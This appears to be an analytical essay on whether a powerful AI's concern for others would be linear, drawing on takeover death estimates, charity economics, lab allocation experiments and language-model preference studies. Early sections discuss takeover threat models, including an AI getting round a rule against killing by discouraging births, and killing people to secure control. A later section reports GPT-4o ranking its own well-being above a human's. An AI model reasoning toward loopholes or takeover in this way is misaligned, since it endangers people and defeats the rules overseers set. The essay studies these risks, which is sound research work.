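Carlsmith accepts that an AI optimizing very hard for long-term outcomes would create a world nearly worthless to people unless at least a significant part of its values were exactly right. He makes an exception for "nice" values. If an AI cares at least somewhat about how things go by people's own standards, small differences between its other values and theirs matter much less. But he has some sympathy for the view that niceness is also hard to get exactly right.

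He is more hopeful about motives that apply to actions. Honest people don't usually search for the most honest thing they could say. They rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons. An AI might similarly rule out every plan that involves killing people or taking power from them, and then choose among the rest. It could do this without having K.

Carlsmith thinks such motives leave more room for error. A program can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its concept of a cat differs a little from ours, but the same difference could matter a great deal if the program had to design the most catlike thing possible. An AI with a linear welfare term has a design task like this, since it searches all possible beings for the one that scores best per unit of resource. Checking whether a plan would kill anyone is a recognition task.

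A rule about actions can still fail if the AI also pursues a long-term goal, because the AI may look for a permitted plan that achieves almost the same thing as the forbidden one. An AI forbidden to kill people, for example, could discourage them from having children and wait for them to die out. Carlsmith also thinks the rule's weight must be finite, because an AI that gave it infinite weight might focus so much on reducing the chance of a violation that it would be of little use for anything else.

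Carlsmith is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls relying on AIs with alien motives extremely scary. His case is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, which have few chances to seize control and which people can still test and correct. It gives some reason to hope that no AI will ever control the Sun's energy without human consent, but less reason to expect good treatment from an AI that did.

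### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Christiano similarly gives a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions.

Greenblatt defines death broadly, to include making people extremely different without their informed consent and uploading people who wouldn't accept it on reflection. The warped humans in Soares's concession could therefore count as dead. Greenblatt also excludes human-like beings that an AI creates later and that don't really derive from people now living, so a galaxy full of minimal beings wouldn't count as human survival.

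The 85% chance that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive included cases where someone else would compensate it for doing so. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He attributed roughly 60% of his hope to trade and 40% to the AI's own care.

Trade also depends on whether the buyer's concern takes the form of W or K. The reader who predicted simulated praise also pointed out that friendly aliens would help only if they thought a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss of humanity. Aliens whose concern took the form of W would rather spend their resources on the trillion.

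Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people because of some quirk of its training. One reason is that, on reflection, it would probably endorse goals less specific than a concern with the humans who happen to be alive. This reasoning is close to Habryka's, and it is equally a reason to doubt that an AI would have a lasting wish to keep those humans alive.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expected about 89% of people to die if an AI took over. Levin thinks people would fight back when they saw what the AI was doing, and that the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. For a large part of humanity to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough to choose a harder way of disarming people that didn't kill them all, but too little to mind billions of accidental deaths. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while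 about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

An AI's care for existing people has to be fairly strong as well as correctly aimed. Greenblatt agrees that a tiny motive could lead an AI to build shelters for people before its factories made Earth uninhabitable, but thinks such a motive probably wouldn't stop the AI from killing them if that made its takeover more likely to succeed. Greenblatt thinks the AI would have to care much more to spare them in that case, and gives about a 30% chance that it would put more than a thousandth of its motivation into keeping people alive.

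### Caring about all sentient life

AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, proposed a much wider concern in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that companies should aim for an AI that robustly cares about sentient life. He suggested that this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Brains seem to understand others with the same circuits they use to understand themselves, since that is most efficient, and he thinks human empathy for animals emerges from this.

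His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. There could be trillions or quadrillions of them, so humans would be a tiny minority. Among a quadrillion sentient beings, eight billion people would be about one in 125,000.

Under a linear sum over sentient life, people could lose even that share, because the minimal being would no longer have to be human-like and could use even fewer resources. If Sutskever is right about empathy, an AI might also empathize most readily with minds built like its own.

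A version of K that covered the wishes of all sentient beings would treat a minority better. People could get most of what they wanted, as long as their wishes didn't conflict with those of the AIs. But K protects people because nobody can add to the set of beings it covers. If the AI counted every new sentient mind as soon as it existed, it could raise the total by making contented minds, and K would work like W.

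Sutskever conceded to Patel that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, though he still wanted companies to consider it. He said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest AI, but he didn't know how. He added that if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life single-mindedly, "we might not like the results." He wondered whether the answer was to avoid building an agent that pursues one reward without limit. Humans tire of one reward and go after another, which is a form of diminishing returns.

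As a long-run solution, Sutskever suggested that people might become part AI by connecting their brains to it, so that they understood whatever it understood. He said he didn't like this solution. It would keep people involved in decisions that AIs would otherwise make for them, but it could also change them a great deal through a series of small steps, each acceptable on its own.

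## Testing for constant trade-offs in people and language models

Like the AI, charitable donors have a limited budget and must choose whose welfare to spend it on. In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg argued that anyone who gives a modest amount and cares only about the recipients should give all of it to one charity.

Suppose you have given $100 to the aid charity CARE and are about to give another $100 to the American Cancer Society. If a stranger had given CARE the first $100, you wouldn't have concluded that CARE now had enough and that you should give to the American Cancer Society instead. CARE's needs are the same whoever gave the money, so your own gift isn't a reason to switch either.

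*The one charity theorem* contains a short proof. Let u be the donor's utility when the charities receive x₁, …, xₙ from the donor, and let uᵢ be the value of one more dollar to charity i. If the total gift is small and u is smooth, then

u(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ u(0) + u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ

This is the same problem the AI faces, with every price equal to one dollar. The whole gift therefore goes to the charity with the largest uᵢ, unless there is an exact tie, which is very unlikely.

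A small donor can do best by giving everything to one charity even if their values aren't linear, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Suppose two charities do equally valuable work, with logarithmic returns, and one already has $100 million and the other $90 million. A donor with $1,000 should give it all to the poorer charity, which would remain the better choice until it had received another $10 million. A donor with $30 million should give $20 million to the poorer charity and $10 million to the richer one. *Philanthropic diversification* lists an exception to the one-charity rule for very large gifts, or gifts to very small charities, because these run into diminishing returns.

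An AI that controlled everything would not be a small donor among larger ones, so it would have no reason to treat a curved welfare term as straight. Landsburg's argument therefore doesn't support the premise that an AI's welfare term is linear. The argument also implies that a person who gives everything to one charity may have a welfare term with strongly diminishing returns, but too little money for them to matter.

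Most donors don't follow the rule and instead give small amounts to a variety of causes (Econlib, 2008). Some say they are hedging, like an investor who holds a mixture of stocks. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, compares the decision to choosing between a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of winning and one with a 50% chance. The better ticket might lose while the other wins, but that is no reason to put money into the worse one. The world needs a variety of approaches to poverty, and a donor can allow for that when judging which charity is best.

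Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected that Landsburg takes the donor's total as fixed. Someone moved by a second appeal may give extra money to it without giving less to the first charity. In the AI's case, this would mean that the welfare budget depends on which beings it can help. Donations alone can't show whether a donor who supports five charities has curved preferences, has five separate budgets, or just enjoys giving five times.

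### Adding up welfare across species

Some donors try to add up welfare with constant weights, and their results illustrate the argument about AI on a small scale. In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities published estimates of several species' *welfare ranges*, meaning the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel, compared with a human's. The median estimates were about a third of the human range for chickens and 3% for shrimp, though both were very uncertain.

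A donor who accepts the medians and adds up welfare will help chickens before people if improving people's lives by a given fraction of their welfare range costs more than three times as much per individual as improving chickens' lives by the same fraction. The donor will help shrimp before chickens if a dollar reaches more than about eleven times as many shrimp. Both conditions are easy to meet because farms keep huge numbers of chickens and even more shrimp, so one change in farming practice can affect many animals.

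Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, are a more extreme case than shrimp. Soil scientists estimated in 2019 that the world's topsoil contains about 440 quintillion of them, or some 55 billion for each person. The best-studied species has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. If welfare were proportional to neurons, nematodes together would still count for nearly 200 times as much as humanity.

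In 2025, Vasco Grilo published calculations on the Effective Altruism Forum of how charities affect nematodes, mites and springtails by changing land use. In many cases, these effects outweighed those on the people or farm animals the charity set out to help. Nobody knows whether nematodes feel anything or, if they do, whether their lives are good or bad on balance. A donor who adds up all these effects could therefore end up judging a malaria charity mainly by whether it leads to more or fewer nematodes, without knowing which is better.

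Nematodes play the part of the minimal being here, and nobody had to design them.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Large funders who take these calculations seriously have mostly declined to give their whole budget to whatever ranks highest. The best-known case is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, explained in 2016 that it practiced *worldview diversification*, putting substantial money behind each moral outlook it found plausible. These outlooks can differ, for example, on whether a chicken's suffering matters a great deal or hardly at all. He defended the policy partly by pointing to diminishing returns within each area, and partly by imagining the agreement that people with different outlooks would make before they knew whose outlook would control the money.

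This is two-stage budgeting with a fixed share for each outlook, so people keep their share however many shrimp a dollar can help. But a corner solution is still possible within an outlook's share. In the share that counts all animals by their welfare ranges, maximizing the sum still favors shrimp over chickens, and could favor nematodes over both.

Critics have attacked the policy from two directions. Ariel Simnegar argued in 2023 that, on reasonable weights, animal welfare is so much more cost-effective that it should get most of the money Open Philanthropy spends on beings alive today. In effect, he was asking the funder to accept a corner solution, where the most cost-effective cause gets everything, or at least to move much closer to one.

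In the same year, Nuño Sempere pointed out that a fixed split can waste money by every outlook's standards. Suppose the last dollar in each area would help ten hens or one person this year, and five hens or two people next year. If the funder moves a dollar from people to hens this year and a dollar from hens to people next year, it helps five more hens and one more person. A funder who keeps the shares fixed misses this trade. Allowing loans between the shares would recover the gain without giving one outlook the whole budget, so Sempere's point is a stronger objection to fixed shares than to splitting the budget.

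Simnegar's objection is harder to answer for anyone who accepts the weights. The funder has to reply that it doesn't fully accept any one set of weights, and that reply wouldn't work for a single AI with a definite utility function.

### Dividing money in the laboratory

Economists can learn more about how people trade their own gain against other people's by changing the price of helping. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous participant. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point paid ten cents. In one task, students divided 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Most students did eight tasks and the rest did eleven. Andreoni and Miller then picked one of each student's tasks at random and paid out the money.

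A selfish student keeps every token. A student who treats the two people's points as perfect substitutes, with equal weights, gives every token to whoever gets more points for it. One who treats them as perfect complements divides the tokens so that both people end up with the same number of points, however many points each person gets per token.

Nearly all the students chose as if they had some stable utility function. Only 18 contradicted themselves, and only three did so seriously. By comparison, 78% of simulated students who chose at random on the eight tasks contradicted themselves.

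In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) moved the experiment to a computer, where participants picked a point on a graph of possible payoffs. Their 2005 working paper reports results for 76 Berkeley undergraduates who each made 50 choices.

| Type of preference | Andreoni and Miller, exact fit | Andreoni and Miller, nearest type | Fisman and colleagues, clear cases |
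|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 22.7% | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| Equal payoffs (perfect complements) | 14.2% | 30.4% | 2.6% |
| Highest total (perfect substitutes) | 6.2% | 22.4% | 2.6% |

The middle column puts every student into the nearest of the three groups, including many who only loosely fit it. Two people in Berkeley (3%) and eleven in the earlier experiment (6%) gave exactly as equal, constant weights would require. (The working paper swaps Andreoni and Miller's exact figures for the last two groups with each other.)

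Averages would have hidden the students with constant trade-offs in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. When students had to give up three points to give the other person one, they passed on 20% of their 40 tokens on average. When they had to give up only a third of a point, they passed on 32%. The average rose by only 12 percentage points across this ninefold change in the exchange rate, even though some students went from giving nothing to giving everything.

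The true number of people with linear preferences could be higher. Suppose a student values another person's point at a fifth of one of her own. Passing on a token never gave the other person more than four points for each point she gave up, so she would keep every token in every task. Her utility function is linear and gives some weight to others, but her choices would look perfectly selfish. An AI whose goals were all linear would be just as hard to tell from one that didn't care about others at all, until it could help them enough for each unit of resources it gave up.

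Fisman and colleagues went on to estimate the shape of each person's preferences with the function

U = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where x is the chooser's own payoff, y is the other person's, and α is the weight on oneself. The curvature ρ works as it did for different kinds of being: 1 means perfect substitutes, 0 means fixed shares, and lower values mean more concern for equality. Fisman and colleagues left out people who kept nearly everything or chose too inconsistently, which left 45. Two of them had a ρ close to 1, and 22 were between 0.1 and 0.9. Five were close to 0, and the other 16 were below it.

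These experiments mix generosity with selfishness, but the AI would be choosing between other beings. In three-person games, Fisman, Kariv and Markovitz found in *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism* that people differ as widely when they divide money between two others as when they divide it between themselves and others. Those who favored a high total over equality in one type of choice tended to do so in the other. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), MBA students divided money between other people and had no stake themselves. Their median ρ was 0.5, and the median for a comparable group of Yale Law School students was 0.53.

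So the typical person in these studies has a curved function, about halfway between constant weights and fixed shares. Such a function can still give almost all the money to the recipient who is cheaper to help if prices differ by much more than the small factors used in the laboratory. With equal weights on two recipients, if a dollar does k times as much for one of them, that recipient gets k^(ρ/(1−ρ)) times as much money as the other. The table shows the cheaper recipient's share.

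| ρ | Dollar goes twice as far | Dollar goes 1,000 times as far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 (the MBA students) | 67% | 99.9% |
| 0 (fixed shares) | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 41% | 3% |

The MBA students' typical preferences look like a compromise when one recipient is twice as expensive to help as the other. At a thousand to one, the same preferences are nearly a corner solution, with only a tenth of a percent of the budget going to the recipient who is more expensive to help, though that could still be a great deal if the budget were the output of a star. Nobody in the laboratory faced ratios like that, and people might well become more protective of the more expensive recipient. An AI that had learned its trade-offs from human choices would have few examples of choices at such extreme ratios.

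### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure the trade-offs that language models make. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair several times, in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer.

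Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model picks the better outcome 92% of the time. The fit improved as models got larger, and the largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in under 1% of the triples tested.

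For the exchange rates, each outcome was a quantity of a single good, such as N lives in a particular country. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and worked out how much of one good was as valuable as a given amount of another. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a), whatever the quantity. If they have different a's, the rate changes as the numbers grow.

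By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. It ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The logarithmic curve could come from how the utilities were measured, so it isn't reassuring evidence that the model has diminishing returns for each nationality. Mazeika and colleagues chose the curve and report that it often fits very well, which rules out a straight line on their scale. But that scale is based on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. If the model prefers 100 lives to 10 about as reliably as it prefers 1,000 to 100, the fitted utilities will be evenly spaced, as they are on a logarithmic curve. A model that valued every life equally but compared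 large numbers by their ratio, as people often do, could produce the same curve.

They do have some evidence that the distances mean more than this, because larger models value a gamble at close to the average of the fitted utilities of its possible results. A stronger check would use gambles over numbers of lives. If a model's utility were truly logarithmic in the number of lives saved, it would rather save 40 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 1,000 or only one.

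Even if the logarithm is right, it doesn't tell us how the model would divide a budget. Take GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, and let J be the number of Japanese lives saved and K the number of American ones. These two functions both fit it:

U = ln(J + K/10)

U = 2 ln(√J + √(K/10))

If everyone saved is Japanese, both formulas give ln J. If everyone is American, both give ln(K/10). They therefore give the same value for every outcome in the experiment, since each outcome includes only one nationality. Now suppose the model can save any 100 people. With the plain sum inside the logarithm, it saves 100 Japanese people and no Americans. With the square roots, it saves 91 Japanese people and 9 Americans. An experiment would have to offer the model outcomes that mix nationalities to tell the two formulas apart.

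### Changing the question

The exchange rates also depend on how the model is asked. The original prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Rewording the prompt made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities much weaker. When GPT-4o could also choose a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives as equal. Letting a model reason before it answers also seems to bring the rates much closer to 1:1.

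*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose between two outcomes, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across these contexts. But their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

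A shift of that size wouldn't offset a hundredfold disadvantage for existing people like the one in the invented example. But it makes it hard to attribute a single set of weights to the model, since the same model could allocate a budget differently when writing a Reddit post than when writing a school essay.

A model's answers can also depend on when it is tested. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated a study of GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem, in which you can sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 30% of the time. Nine days later, with the same prompt and model version, it gave that answer 14% of the time.

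Most of this work treats inconsistent choices as random noise around one underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption. If it holds, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, even when the prompt and the order of the options were held constant. A mixture of several rankings predicted models' choices better than one ranking did.

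An AI whose ranking changes from one decision to the next has no single set of weights to which consumer theory can be applied. These changes could lead it to spread a budget around even if each ranking were linear. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from diminishing returns.

Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to which outcomes a model will pursue. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a harder test, in which models produce work for a competition after being told that a sponsor will fund a certain outcome if their entry wins. The outcome is sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low, and judges compare the work from the two cases.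 The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how well the models worked. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looks at which real tasks models choose, rather than at their answers about imaginary outcomes. It cites another 2026 study of such choices, which found only moderate consistency.

Researchers have tested newer models' preferences, but not whether their trade-offs are constant. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model chooses between two people, companies or countries, for example by whose growing influence it would welcome more. The choices don't involve quantities, so the rankings can't be used to calculate an exchange rate between lives or to plot how value changes with quantity.

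### Giving a model a budget

In a few experiments, models do have to divide something. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of task as the students. They told the model that it was a human decision maker and had it divide 100 points between itself and another participant 25 times, at prices that changed each time. They ran the whole series 100 times.

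GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than the Americans who did the same tasks. It gave its own payoff and the other participant's almost equal weight, while people put about three-quarters of the weight on their own. Its ρ was 0.52, compared with 0.33 for people, which is somewhat closer to a constant trade-off. But if helping one participant cost twice as much as helping the other, the model would still give only about two-thirds of the money to whoever was cheaper to help.

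However, this depended on how Chen and colleagues worded the prices. They had first written "1 point = X units". When they switched to "Y points = 1 unit", which describes the same budgets, the model's consistency score in the giving task fell from 0.997 to 0.698, where 1 is perfect, and the model tended to buy slightly more for whichever person was more expensive to help. When they replaced the free choice with a list of 11 options, the model chose corners much more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that it was relying on phrases common in its training text, such as an equal split in one format and all or nothing in the other. If so, a corner in the data can come from the format of the question rather than from any welfare term.

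Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the budget tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All four scored between 0.968 and 0.999 for consistency when dividing points with someone else. Switching to multiple choice made Llama and Qwen less consistent but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek, so stronger models may be less sensitive to the format. These scores don't measure curvature, because someone who always gives all the points to one person and someone who always splits them evenly can both be perfectly consistent.

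Other studies leave out prices and look at how models divide resources. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models mostly choose allocations on the efficient frontier, even when the payoffs are very unequal. People were more willing to give up efficiency for equality. This suggests that models give less weight to equal payoffs than people do, but it is weak evidence of constant weights, because many ways of sharing are efficient, as is giving everything to one person.

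In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divide money among two, four or five requests for aid. The median gap between what they gave people whose troubles had structural causes and what they gave people who had caused their own was $165. Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on this gap, which grew to $280 when the prompt told models to go by need and to $381 when it told them to go by merit.

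*EconEvals* (2025) comes closer to testing a trade-off. A model assigns a company's workers to tasks and has to balance revenue against equal pay, with no guidance on how much each matters. Giving the biggest tasks to the most productive workers raises revenue, while sharing them out makes pay more equal. The model also does separate runs with only one of the two goals. These runs help to show whether an intermediate result comes from how the model weighs the goals or from doing the task badly, which is hard to tell from the other experiments.

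Researchers could test whether a model has a linear welfare term by telling it how much each kind of being gains from a dollar, letting it divide a budget freely, and varying the gains over several orders of magnitude. A model with such a term would move its whole budget from one kind of being to another at a particular ratio of gains, and that ratio would stay the same if the budget were a thousand times larger. None of these experiments does this with different kinds of beings, and the budget tasks with varying prices have so far covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

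### When a model stops balancing

A model could also put its whole budget into one option because it loses track of a nonlinear goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) had language models manage simple simulated quantities over many rounds. Some tasks resembled an animal's needs, where too much food is as bad as too little. Others resembled an economy with several goods, each with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to keep them in balance.

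The models often understood this and did well at first. But some later began to maximize a single quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they usually didn't recover. In other runs, the same models kept everything in balance to the end.

Consumer theory doesn't explain this, because the models were making things worse by the goal in their instructions. Their behavior resembles that of Metoyer's small agents, which never learned the harmless policy that would have scored best. Pihlakas and Kuriakose used very simple tasks, and later models may drift less. But someone who checked only the formula of a welfare term, and found a separate logarithm for every kind of being, would have predicted a mixture in every round. These models also had goals that called for a mixture, and they would have produced one in a short test.
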